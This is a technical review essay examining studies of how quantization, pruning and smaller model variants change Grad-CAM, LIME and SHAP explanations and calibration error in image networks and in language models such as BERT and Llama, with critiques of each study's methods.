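Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, found that quantization, which only rounds the weights, changes explanations much more in some networks than in others. They trained five well-known image networks on two tasks, telling pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, and then rounded the weights to 8 and 4 bits without further training.

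They correlated each quantized network's Grad-CAM and LIME maps with the original's. They also measured faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. A larger difference means the map better identifies the regions that affect the network's confidence.

| Network | Grad-CAM correlation, 8 bits | LIME correlation, 8 bits | LIME correlation, 4 bits | LIME gap, original | LIME gap, 8 bits |
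|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.110 | 0.097 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.425 | 0.406 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.127 | 0.086 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.156 | 0.179 |

At 8 bits, DenseNet161's LIME maps were almost the same as before compression, while EfficientNet-B0's had little in common with the original's. The overlap score for the hottest 20% of pixels was 0.799 for DenseNet161 and 0.143 for EfficientNet-B0, barely above the 0.11 expected by chance.

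Rabbi and colleagues do not report the accuracy of any of these networks, mentioning only a "marginal reduction" after quantization. The quantized networks are plausibly about as accurate as the originals, especially at 8 bits, but without the figures we can't tell how much the explanations changed for a known difference in accuracy.

They conclude that quantization preserved faithfulness. The Grad-CAM results mostly support this. At 8 bits, the gap changed by at most 0.02 in four networks and rose by 0.066 in EfficientNet-B0. LIME's gaps changed more. MobileNetV2's nearly tripled, while VGG19's fell from 0.425 to 0.336 at 4 bits.

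The tests do not support their further inference that the features behind the original predictions stayed nearly the same. Each network was tested with its own maps, so two networks could get the same gap while relying on different regions. A more direct test would take the regions that the original's map ranks highest and remove them from the compressed network's input. If the compressed network's confidence fell as far as the original's did, that would suggest both networks rely on those regions.

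The gaps are hard to interpret because the tasks have only two classes. The deletion test gradually turns the picture black, but a network whose only classes are pizza and steak has to divide its confidence between them even for a black picture. If it classifies a black picture as "steak", its confidence in "steak" may stay high however well the map ranked the regions. Running the test on random maps would show what gap to expect from an uninformative explanation.

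### Does the network change, or only LIME's map?

LIME uses random samples, so part of the difference between two of its maps may be noise. If rerunning LIME on one network gives maps with a correlation of r, and the noise is independent and equally large in both networks, then

observed correlation ≈ r × correlation without noise

The meaning of EfficientNet-B0's score of 0.228 therefore depends on how much LIME's maps vary between reruns on the original model. If reruns have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation without noise is about 0.25, and the explanations really have changed. If reruns have a correlation of only 0.25, the correlation without noise is about 0.91, and most of the apparent change is noise. Rabbi and colleagues report neither reruns nor LIME's settings, such as the number of samples.

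MobileNetV2's low correlation may be due to LIME. The model's gap was only 0.056 before quantization, so LIME had barely identified the regions that mattered to the original. A low correlation with such a map does not show that the basis for the network's predictions has changed. But weak maps can't be the whole explanation, because DenseNet161's maps were almost identical after quantization even though its gap of 0.110 was smaller than EfficientNet-B0's 0.156.

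The Grad-CAM results also suggest that the networks differ. Grad-CAM, which uses no random samples, likewise ranks EfficientNet-B0 last, MobileNetV2 fourth and ResNet18 third. Grad-CAM alone would be weak evidence, because gradients can change a lot when outputs barely change, but LIME has different weaknesses and gives the same ranking except for the order of the top two. Quantization therefore probably affected EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2 more than the others, although LIME's noise may exaggerate the difference.

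If the researchers used the same random samples for both networks, the low LIME correlations would mostly reflect differences between the two networks' outputs for pictures with missing patches.

Rabbi and colleagues attribute the differences to the networks' designs. In DenseNet161, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, which may help limit the effect of rounding errors. MobileNetV2 uses small filters that each process a single channel, so rounding errors may have fewer weights over which to cancel out. EfficientNet-B0 contains similar filters, but the researchers attribute its results to the way its designers scaled its depth, width and image size together. They did not test any of these explanations by changing one feature of a network at a time. They note that earlier work by Kerkouri and colleagues, on networks quantized during training, also found EfficientNet-B0 highly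 sensitive.

### Images on which the answer changed

A high average correlation can hide a few very different maps. DenseNet161's Grad-CAM correlation at 8 bits averaged 0.977, but its standard deviation across images was 0.147. That spread would be consistent with about 98% of images having nearly identical maps before and after compression and the other 2% having unrelated ones.

Some of the unrelated maps may belong to images that the quantized network classified differently. Rabbi and colleagues looked separately at images that the original network classified correctly but the quantized one got wrong. At 8 bits, the average Grad-CAM correlation on these images ranged from −0.626 to −0.051 across networks on the food photographs, and from −0.358 to −0.108 on the vehicles. The ranges at 4 bits were similar. The overlap of the hottest pixels was generally below 0.12, about the level expected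 by chance.

The researchers take this to mean that the quantized network changed its answer because it relied on different parts of the picture. But they do not state which class each map was computed for. If each was computed for its own network's answer, the original's map shows the evidence for "pizza" and the quantized network's map shows the evidence for "steak". On a plate with both foods, the two maps would highlight different places even if the networks were identical.

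With only two classes, evidence for one is usually evidence against the other, and Grad-CAM discards negative values. Its maps for "pizza" and "steak" would therefore tend to highlight opposite parts of the picture, which alone could produce negative correlations. A tiny rounding error could change the prediction from 51% pizza to 51% steak and reverse the map without changing what the network detects. Ruling this out would require comparing maps for the same class. The study doesn't report how many images changed prediction, so a handful of them could determine some of the averages.

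### Other networks and pruning methods

The network's design also matters for pruning. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) pruned two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use attention to relate them. They retrained each network on ImageNet after every round of pruning and measured how much of the heat fell inside the hand-drawn outlines in the Pascal VOC dataset.

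In the two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, this share stayed about the same or rose, even when heavy pruning lowered accuracy. In the transformers it mostly fell along with accuracy, although maps of their attention weights were steadier. The convolutional results conflict with the fall that Park and colleagues found on the same collection. Park and colleagues used a different network and retrained on only a few thousand photographs, while Cassano and colleagues retrained on all of ImageNet, so the amount of retraining data may explain part of the difference.

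The effect of quantization may also depend on which layer is quantized. In *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, Chung, Kim and Choi (2025) rounded three networks to 4 bits one layer at a time and reported that errors in early layers disturbed the heat maps most. Their workshop paper covers 500 images and gives no accuracy figures, so the result is tentative.

The pruning method can matter more than the network. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, using two networks and three training runs for each setting. It measured how much the hottest 20% of pixels in the pruned network's map overlapped with those in the original's. It also measured how much the network's confidence fell after masking the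 regions ranked highest in its own map.

Two of the methods, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients to choose which weights to keep. As pruning increased, the heat maps of these networks grew less like the original's. Masking the highlighted regions still lowered the networks' confidence about as much as before, even with 95% of the weights removed, so the maps remained faithful to the pruned networks though they no longer described the original well.

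Removing the smallest weights preserved both similarity and faithfulness at first, but both collapsed under heavy pruning, along with accuracy. Random pruning ruined them almost immediately. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Khalid and colleagues trained the networks after pruning with the gradient-based methods SNIP and GraSP, but did not retrain them after removing the smallest weights or random ones. The advantage of SNIP and GraSP may therefore come partly from the training.

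They also examined why the heat maps collapsed. In a ResNet-50 for chest X-rays with 95% of its smallest weights removed, nearly all the gradients that Grad-CAM uses were close to zero, compared with 29.2% in the original. The feature maps were still active, but Grad-CAM multiplies them by these gradients, so its heat maps became weak or diffuse.

Grad-CAM may be working correctly when it produces a nearly blank heat map. Gradients near zero mean that small changes in the feature maps barely affect the network's score for the disease. If that score hardly depends on the X-ray any more, the heat map should be nearly blank.

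## Explanations and calibration measured together in language models

*Compressed Models are NOT Trust-equivalent to Their Large Counterparts* (Rai, Shelke, Kothari and Awekar) defines models as trust-equivalent if they rely on the same input features and have similar calibration. A revised version of the paper, *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025), explains the purpose of this concept with the example of an engineer who has already validated a large model for a critical use. The engineer wants to know whether a smaller model can be trusted in the same way as the large one, not whether it is trustworthy in general.

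The definition sets no threshold for how similar the two models must be. Taken literally, it would exclude even a retrained copy of the original, because retraining changes both explanations and calibration. The scores therefore mean little unless they are compared with those expected from chance and from retraining.

### BERT-base and four smaller models

In the first version of the paper, Rai and colleagues compared BERT-base with DistilBERT and three smaller models, BERT-Medium, BERT-Mini and BERT-Tiny. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million weights, while BERT-Tiny has two layers and about 4 million. One task was to spot duplicate Quora questions, where BERT-base and DistilBERT were within a point of each other in accuracy. The other task, SNLI, was to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI has about 10,000 test pairs.

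For each model, the researchers used LIME and SHAP to list the ten features that mattered most to a prediction. The overlap between BERT-base's list and a smaller model's, measured by Jaccard score, ranged from 0.372 to 0.669, depending on the model, the task and the explainer. The researchers concluded that the smaller models reach their decisions differently from BERT-base.

They interpret the highest score as meaning that two thirds of the features are shared, but a Jaccard score is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two lists of ten with a score of 0.669 share about eight features, and two with a score of 0.372 share about 5.4.

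Ten words are also a large part of these short texts. An SNLI pair averages about 22 words, and a pair of Quora questions is about as long. Two random lists of ten from 22 words share 4.5 words on average, which gives a Jaccard score of about 0.29. The real chance level is probably higher, because LIME normally counts a repeated word as one feature and paired sentences often repeat words. One SNLI pair in the revised paper, about a long jumper, has 34 words but only 27 different ones. For a pair with 18 different words, the score expected by chance is about 0.38.

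The pairs also vary in length, and short pairs raise the average chance score more than long ones lower it. If half the pairs had 15 words and half had 29, the average length would still be 22, but the average chance score would be about 0.35 instead of 0.29.

The highest score is therefore far above chance, while the lowest is close to it. A score near chance could mean that the two models use different words, or that the lists are full of words that hardly matter. A list of ten from a 22-word pair includes nearly half the words, and small shifts can easily reorder the weak ones. Lists of the top three would be a better test on texts this short.

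The overlap depended on the explainer as well as the models. LIME gave higher overlaps than SHAP for the BERT models, but lower ones for a second family of models described below. Rai and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods.

### No retrained BERT-base for comparison

The study did not include a second BERT-base trained with a different random seed, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of retraining. Zafar and colleagues found that two copies of a model trained with different seeds shared about 79% of their top words under SHAP, which is close to the eight in ten that corresponds to the score of 0.669. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zafar and colleagues used different tasks and compared only the top quarter of the words. Still, it is quite possible that a retrained BERT-base would have agreed with the first one no better than the closest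 smaller model did.

Three of the four smaller models are also not compressed versions of BERT-base in the usual sense. BERT-Medium, BERT-Mini and BERT-Tiny have the same general design with fewer and narrower layers, but their developers pretrained them separately instead of deriving them from BERT-base. Only DistilBERT reuses some of BERT-base's weights. A difference between BERT-base and BERT-Tiny may therefore be a difference between two separately trained models rather than an effect of compression.

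An earlier paper from the same group, *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024), uses the word "compressed" just as loosely. It treats BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, as the original and BERT-base as one of five compressed versions. The paper reports very low similarity in behaviour even among the smaller models. If compression mainly removed parts of a common original, one would expect the smaller models to behave somewhat alike. Separate training would produce low similarity among all the models.

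The revised paper drops the word "compressed" from its title and moves its main experiment to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights:

| Model | Size (GB) | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on Quora pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 138.0 | 91.10% | 92.30% |
| Llama-2 13B | 26.0 | 88.34% | 89.10% |
| Llama-2 7B | 13.5 | 85.49% | 89.00% |

Rai and colleagues again found generally low overlap and different calibration, with no consistent relationship between model size and calibration quality. They chose the Llama-2 family partly because, they state, Meta trained each size independently from scratch. The result is useful to anyone replacing a Llama-2 model with a smaller one, but it is not evidence about compression, because none of the three models derives from another. All three also ran with 4-bit weights during the additional training for the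 two tasks, so the comparison includes no full-precision original.

### Calibration of the BERT models

The calibration results for the BERT models are more informative, because they come from large test sets and do not depend on an explainer. These are the figures for SNLI:

| Model | Average confidence | Predictions above 0.9 confidence | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
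| BERT-base | 95.8% | 88.0% | 0.057 | 0.16 | 90.1% |
| DistilBERT | 94.4% | 83.9% | 0.065 | 0.19 | 87.9% |
| BERT-Medium | 92.8% | 79.0% | 0.047 | 0.18 | 88.1% |
| BERT-Mini | 87.5% | 63.9% | 0.024 | 0.21 | 85.1% |
| BERT-Tiny | 81.0% | 44.2% | 0.018 | 0.29 | 79.2% |

The last column gives estimated accuracy, calculated as average confidence minus ECE. The estimate is exact if a model is overconfident in every bin and a lower bound otherwise. The researchers report that all five models were generally overconfident, so the estimates should be close. For BERT-base on the Quora pairs, the same subtraction gives 90.9%, and the reported accuracy is 90.85%.

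BERT-Tiny has the lowest ECE but also the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy is at most 82.8% (average confidence plus ECE), while BERT-base's is at least 90.1%. BERT-Tiny is better calibrated because it makes more mistakes and is much less confident. It would be a poor choice for a user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.9, because it gives such answers for 44% of the pairs, compared with 88% for BERT-base.

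The Brier score, which also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is worst for BERT-Tiny. A simple explanation is that BERT-Tiny makes about twice as many mistakes as BERT-base. Rai and colleagues instead attribute the score to the smaller models being generally underconfident, which conflicts with their finding that all the models were overconfident. The smaller models are less confident than BERT-base, but their confidence still tends to exceed their accuracy.

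On SNLI, the maximum calibration error was 0.38 for BERT-base and 0.04 for BERT-Tiny, but the 0.38 probably comes from a single mistake. Only 0.01% of BERT-base's predictions, about one in 10,000, had a confidence between 0.3 and 0.4. If that prediction was wrong, the gap between confidence and accuracy in its bin equals its confidence. The Quora figures (0.24 and 0.06) are more reliable, because every non-empty bin held at least around 450 of BERT-base's predictions.

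DistilBERT's calibration stayed close to BERT-base's. On the Quora pairs, both models had an ECE of 0.07. DistilBERT's average confidence was 97.3% and BERT-base's was 97.9%, and they made 92.3% and 94.1% of their predictions, respectively, with confidence above 90%. DistilBERT's plot of accuracy against confidence was also closer to BERT-base's than the other models' plots were. On SNLI, the two models' ECEs differed by 0.008. With 10,000 pairs, sampling error alone makes each ECE uncertain by about 0.003, and retraining a model can easily shift it by 0.01.

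BERT-Medium's ECE on the Quora pairs was 0.068, again almost the same as BERT-base's, and its implied accuracy was only about a point lower. ECE changed substantially only for BERT-Mini (0.039) and BERT-Tiny (0.024), whose implied accuracies were about 2.5 and 7 points lower. On the Quora pairs, then, the models with nearly equal accuracy also had nearly equal ECE. The study shows that models of different sizes can be calibrated differently, but gives little evidence that this happens when their accuracy matches.

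### Removing attention layers from larger models

Tropeano and colleagues avoid two of these problems. They compared each model with a copy of itself that had some attention layers removed and was not retrained. Any difference therefore comes from the pruning or the explainer's random samples, not from a second training run. They chose attention layers because removing a few does little harm to a language model. In earlier work they cite, removing eight attention layers lowered Mistral 7B's average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight of the feed-forward layers between them lowered it to 0.534.

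They tested Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and two sizes of Qwen-3 (4B and 8B), and removed up to 16 of each model's 32 or 36 attention layers. The eight datasets fall into three groups:

| Kind of task | Datasets | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Science and general knowledge questions | ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, OpenBookQA | 4 |
| Sentiment of tweets and film reviews | TweetEval, Rotten Tomatoes, SST-2 | 3, 2 and 2 |
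| Yes-or-no questions about a passage, and whether one text follows from another | BoolQ, RTE | 2 |

For 200 texts from each dataset, the researchers computed LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations with three random seeds and measured their comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Faithful explanations score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. Each explanation used only three times as many random variations of the text as the text had features. A 150-word passage would get about 450 variations, which is few for methods that can be unstable even with thousands.

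Removing up to eight layers lowered accuracy by less than 0.06 in most cases, and the pruned models still tended to rely on similar top features. For Mistral on ARC Easy, the original model and the model with one layer removed shared nearly all of LIME's top features, whether the list had five, ten or 20 entries. Overlap that high also suggests that random sampling contributed little to the difference between the lists, perhaps because both models received the same samples. Overlap usually declined as more layers were removed.

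The researchers also counted how often each finding held. Across five models, eight datasets and two explainers, explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations. Calibration, which involves no explainer, worsened in 31 of 40. However, these counts cover the whole range up to 16 layers, by which point accuracy had often fallen sharply too. Llama-3's accuracy on ARC Easy, for example, fell from 0.815 to 0.564. The counts therefore can't show whether explanations deteriorate while accuracy holds.

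### One missing layer on BoolQ

One case does show a large change at equal accuracy. Llama-3 8B answered the BoolQ questions almost equally well before and after the removal of a single layer, but its explanations changed completely:

| Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (LIME) | Sufficiency (LIME) | Comprehensiveness (SHAP) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 | 0.272 | 0.060 |
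| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 | 0.128 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.230 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.821 | 0.369 | 0.126 | 0.284 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 | 0.266 | 0.062 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 | 0.247 | 0.070 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.123 | 0.233 | 0.055 |

With one layer removed, deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.088 on average, compared with 0.384 before the removal. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.349, compared with 0.127 before. LIME and SHAP both became much worse at finding the words that the answer depended on, but this decline did not show up in accuracy or ECE.

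The recovery is just as odd, because Tropeano and colleagues removed layers cumulatively, so the first layer was still missing when comprehensiveness returned to 0.369. The model was evidently explainable without that layer. The pattern was not specific to BoolQ. LIME's comprehensiveness also dropped significantly on ARC Easy, OpenBookQA and RTE when Llama-3 lost its first layer, and it recovered by the time the third was removed.

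The researchers suggest, but did not test, that removing a layer can weaken the model's reliance on informative and noisy features to different degrees, which would make faithfulness go up and down. The model with one layer removed may also have responded strangely to texts with missing words, which LIME, SHAP and both faithfulness measures use. The explanations also covered words in the prompt, such as "Question" and "Answer", so some of the change may concern the prompt's format rather than the passage. Deleting the words that mattered most to the original model from the pruned model's input would help to narrow down the cause. If confidence fell as sharply as it did in the original, the pruned model would still depend on those words, and the explainers would have failed to find them.

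### When lower confidence looks like lower faithfulness

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are differences in confidence, so they shrink when a model becomes less confident overall. If a model's confidence in its answer is 0.9, and falls to 0.5 without the top words and to 0.8 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.1. Halving all the model's raw scores changes neither its answers nor the ranking of words by importance, but the three confidences become 0.75, 0.5 and 0.67. Comprehensiveness then falls to 0.25 and sufficiency to 0.08, although the explanation is as good as before.

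This problem affects the general pattern that Tropeano and colleagues found, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency both tended to fall with pruning. A fall in comprehensiveness counts against the explanations, but a fall in sufficiency counts in their favour. A model that has merely become less confident would show both.

A general loss of confidence does not explain the BoolQ result. ECE limits how far average confidence can be from accuracy, so Llama-3's average confidence on BoolQ was between 0.761 and 0.881 before pruning and between 0.761 and 0.879 with one layer removed. It therefore fell by at most 0.12, while comprehensiveness fell by 0.296. These two figures come from slightly different sets, because the faithfulness tests used 200 of the 3,270 questions. Sufficiency also rose sharply, whereas a general loss of confidence would have lowered it.

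In other cases, lower confidence could account for nearly all of the change in explanation scores. Removing eight layers from Qwen-3 8B lowered its comprehensiveness on ARC Challenge from 0.273 to 0.227 and its sufficiency from 0.122 to 0.088. Accuracy plus ECE fell by a similar amount, about 0.04, from 0.891 to 0.851. This sum equals average confidence for a model that is overconfident throughout.

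For Llama-2 on the same questions, the sum was 0.800 before pruning and 0.801 with 16 layers removed, so confidence had apparently not fallen. Yet comprehensiveness fell from 0.255 to 0.194, and sufficiency rose from 0.140 to 0.160. This looks like a real loss of faithfulness, but accuracy also fell, from 0.434 to 0.365. A fairer experiment would rescale each pruned model's raw scores until its average confidence matched the original's, then compare faithfulness.

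### Calibration after pruning

Tropeano and colleagues report that changes in calibration do not follow changes in accuracy. In many of their results, however, the two are closely linked, and the direction depends on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident at the start:

| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ARC Challenge | 0 | 0.434 | 0.366 | 0.80 |
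| | 8 | 0.430 | 0.358 | 0.79 |
| | 16 | 0.365 | 0.436 | 0.80 |
| Mistral, Rotten Tomatoes | 0 | 0.858 | 0.226 | 0.63 |
| | 4 | 0.747 | 0.104 | 0.64 |
| | 8 | 0.803 | 0.164 | 0.64 |

The values in the last column are based on the assumption that a model's confidence is either too high in every bin or too low in every bin. They equal accuracy plus ECE for Llama-2 on ARC Challenge, where it was badly overconfident, and accuracy minus ECE for Mistral on Rotten Tomatoes, where it was underconfident.

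Confidence hardly changed in either model. As Llama-2 lost accuracy, the gap between its confidence and accuracy widened, and ECE rose. Mistral's accuracy fell closer to its already low confidence, which cut ECE by more than half. A team that looked only at ECE would have concluded that pruning improved Mistral, although it now made almost twice as many mistakes.

The two Qwen models were the main exception to the general worsening, as their calibration error fell on the sentiment tasks when layers were removed. Tropeano and colleagues think that pruning lowered both confidence and accuracy on these tasks and narrowed the gap between them. BERT-Tiny's low ECE also came with lower confidence and accuracy. In both studies, a smaller model can be better calibrated and still be a worse replacement.

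Results on the sentiment tasks also swung widely. Mistral's accuracy on TweetEval rose from 0.457 to 0.586 with 13 layers removed, and its ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.009, which is almost perfect calibration. With three more layers removed, accuracy fell to 0.490 and ECE rose to 0.076. Llama-3's accuracy on the same tweets rose from 0.520 to 0.624 with eight layers removed, then dropped to 0.387 with nine.

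Tropeano and colleagues attribute the swings to short answers. A label such as "positive" may be a single token (a word or part of a word), so noise in that token's probability affects the result directly, while longer answers average the noise over several tokens. A model's bias toward one label may also contribute. The models received no examples of the task, and if removing a layer makes "negative" slightly more likely on every text, many texts that were narrowly labeled "positive" will switch together.

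Calibration sometimes changes even when accuracy stays almost the same. Removing eight layers from Llama-2 lowered its accuracy on BoolQ from 0.777 to 0.765, which was not a statistically significant change, but raised its ECE from 0.029 to 0.071. Removing 16 layers from Llama-3 lowered its BoolQ accuracy by only 1.4 points but doubled its ECE from 0.060 to 0.121. BoolQ has enough questions that sampling error is unlikely to explain either increase in ECE.

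### Explanations that still look right to people

Tropeano and colleagues tested whether explanations still matched human judgment by comparing the words that LIME and SHAP ranked highest with the words that human annotators considered relevant. Four annotators each marked eight texts per dataset, three of which were the same for everyone, giving 23 different texts per dataset. The match stayed broadly stable under pruning and declined only slightly as more layers were removed.

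Someone who finds a pruned model's explanations sensible may therefore not notice that they have become less faithful. But 23 texts are few, and the annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, they scored 0.66 for ARC Easy but only 0.29 for BoolQ, the dataset with the most striking loss of faithfulness. A comparison with such uncertain annotations could easily miss a moderate change in the explanations.

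### Where accuracy held

Stable accuracy means little if the model is guessing. Llama-2 had an accuracy of 0.494 on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative. With layers removed, it scored exactly 0.491 at 15 of the 16 pruning levels. Negative sentences make up 49.1% of the test set, so the pruned model was almost certainly answering "negative" every time. Meanwhile, LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.108 to 0.271, fell to −0.012 and rose again to 0.246. Because the original model had no ability on this task to preserve, these swings don't show that explanations can become unstable while a model keeps its ability. OpenBookQA has a milder form of this problem, since none of the five original models scored above 0.332, where guessing gives 0.25.

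A better test of the main question uses one pruning level and only the cases in which accuracy did not change significantly. With eight layers removed, 20 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset meet this condition. The comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations fell significantly in seven of them, rose significantly in five and did not change significantly in eight. Excluding OpenBookQA and Llama-2 on SST-2 leaves 14 cases, with a significant fall in five, a significant rise in four and no significant change in five.

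This count is limited because RTE has only 277 examples, so a real loss of accuracy there could go undetected, and because one significant result in 20 tests would be expected by chance. Explanations often change when accuracy holds, but accuracy doesn't predict the direction, and the even split does not suggest that they usually get worse. The clearest pattern is on BoolQ, where comprehensiveness fell for all three models whose accuracy held, from 0.282 to 0.112 in Llama-2 but only from 0.344 to 0.316 in Mistral.

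The ECE results are similarly mixed. For Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, ECE can be compared in 13 of the cases with no significant change in accuracy. It rose in seven and fell in six, and most of the changes were small. The three largest were all increases in Llama-2, on SST-2, RTE and BoolQ. Only the BoolQ increase comes from a large test on which the model was clearly better than chance.

Together, the two studies justify checking explanations and calibration separately after compression, because matching accuracy did not guarantee that either was preserved. The firm evidence comes from the pruned models, where each copy shares its weights with the original. The BERT results fit the same conclusion but can't establish it without a retrained BERT-base for comparison. DistilBERT, the only one of the four that inherited weights from BERT-base, kept nearly the same calibration. Neither study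 supports the stronger claim that a compressed model of equal accuracy will usually be harder to explain or less well calibrated.

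## Calibration and internal activity in quantized language models

Removing attention layers from a language model sometimes, but not always, changed its calibration at equal accuracy. Two studies seem to disagree about whether quantization changes calibration. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) reports that storing weights at 4 bits raises calibration error. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) reports mostly stable calibration and nothing that should discourage engineers from quantizing.

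### Confidence at 4 bits

Proskurina and colleagues tested 13 models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. The models came from the BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and first LLaMA families, which newer ones have long since replaced. The researchers quantized the models with GPTQ, which runs sample text through a model and rounds the weights so that each layer's outputs stay close to the original's. They then ran the models on six tests, including HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC Easy.

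A model's confidence in an option came from the probability of writing out the whole option, compared with the other options. This makes long answers look very certain. If one 20-word ending is only 1.2 times as likely as its rival at each word, it is 38 times as likely overall, which gives a confidence of about 97%. These are the HellaSwag results for the models with about 7 billion weights, in percent:

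| Model | Accuracy before | Average confidence | Average probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46.49 | 96.26 → 96.30 | 46.24 → 45.23 |
| OPT | 50.51 | 96.51 → 96.50 | 50.37 → 49.78 |
| Mistral | 61.30 | 96.85 → 96.89 | 61.14 → 59.73 |
| LLaMA | 56.94 | 96.80 → 96.48 | 56.83 → 53.69 |

The average probability of the correct answer fell significantly in all four models, which the researchers describe as a loss of confidence in true labels. But when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option for every question, the correct option gets a probability near 1 if the model is right and near 0 if it is wrong, so the average is almost the same as accuracy, as the table shows. LLaMA's fall from 56.83 to 53.69 probably means it got about three more questions in 100 wrong.

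LLaMA's calibration error on HellaSwag rose from 37.8 to 41.9 points. Its average confidence hardly changed, so most of the increase probably came from lost accuracy. The increase is therefore weak evidence that calibration gets worse while accuracy holds.

The expected calibration errors (ECE) for the three tests with two answer options are harder to rely on. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. On a story-completion test, the smallest OPT model had an average confidence of 94.1% and an accuracy of 58.8%, so its ECE must be at least 35 points, but the paper gives 5.9. On BoolQ, the ECE for ten of the 13 models equals average confidence minus 37.8 points, whatever their accuracy. About 37.8% of BoolQ's questions have the answer "no", so the calculation may have compared confidence with that share instead of with the model's accuracy.

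Proskurina and colleagues also found that confidence changed most on questions where the original model was unsure. This would happen even if rounding changed the gap between two answers' raw scores equally on every question. Widening that gap by 0.2 raises a confidence of 50% to 55%, but a confidence of 95% only to 95.9%.

### Confidence in one-token answers

Singh and Sajjad tested Phi-2, Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 at 8 and 4 bits. Their 4-bit scheme, NF4, needs no sample text. They used BoolQ, PIQA, HellaSwag, film reviews, and online comments that might be toxic. Each answer was a single token, such as "True" or "B", and they took the probability of that token as the model's confidence.

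The study measured adaptive calibration error, which resembles expected calibration error (ECE) but puts the same number of predictions in each bin and calculates the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each answer option. It shows the results in a chart without giving the values. At lower precision, the error tended to fall for Mistral but rose or stayed level for the two Qwen models. For Llama-2 at 4 bits, it rose on some datasets and fell on others.

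Accuracy usually fell by 1–4%, with a few larger losses. On the toxic comments, the 4-bit Llama-2 lost 14% of its accuracy and its confidence fell by 13%. Its confidence also fell by 11% on PIQA, and Mistral's fell by 10% on HellaSwag, but the researchers don't report a large loss of accuracy in either case. A team that accepts only answers above a fixed confidence level would probably accept fewer from these quantized models.

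### What explains the disagreement

Precision can't explain the difference between the two studies' results, because both used 4-bit weights. The choice of models doesn't fully explain it either, since both studies included Mistral 7B. In the study by Proskurina and colleagues, Mistral's calibration error also rose modestly, by 0.8 points on ARC Easy and 2.1 on OpenBookQA.

*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares two quantization methods, NF4 and GPTQ, on the same eight models and nine datasets. ECE was worse than the original model's in 67% of the 72 model and dataset combinations with NF4 and in 58–74% with GPTQ, depending on the sample text, so neither method is clearly safer by this count.

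GPTQ shifted average confidence by 0.049 when its samples were the kind of web text that Proskurina and colleagues used, compared with 0.019 for NF4. But the largest drops in confidence in the two older studies came from NF4. The studies also measured confidence differently, which is a better explanation. Whole-answer confidence on HellaSwag was already near 97%, so it had little room to rise and would fall only if the options' probabilities moved much closer together. Confidence in a one-token answer usually has more room to change.

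Neither study changed one factor at a time, so this explanation is uncertain. But their results conflict less than their conclusions. Each found mostly small changes in both directions and a few large ones. Yang and colleagues found that ECE worsened somewhat more often than it improved, but accuracy also fell in 76–85% of their combinations. Their counts don't separate the cases in which accuracy held.

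All these results concern short answers or multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues leave long answers, and confidence that a model expresses in words, to future work. Compression changed far more answers in multi-step mathematics than in short factual questions, so stable calibration on short answers may not hold for reasoning models.

### Choosing the sample text

Yang and colleagues also found that the sample text used by GPTQ can affect how closely a quantized model follows the original. In one of their datasets, SQuAD 2.0, the model has to decide whether a passage answers a question. When the sample text came from Wikipedia, the quantized models made the same decision as the originals on 74% of the questions. When three quarters of the samples were questions the original was unsure about, agreement rose to 85%.

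The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Without it, the models compressed using the second mix agreed with their originals 94% of the time. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, models compressed using that mix agreed with their originals 82% of the time, compared with 86% for NF4. A team that needs its model to decline unanswerable questions may therefore want different sample text from one that needs it to choose among options.

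### What temperature scaling can repair

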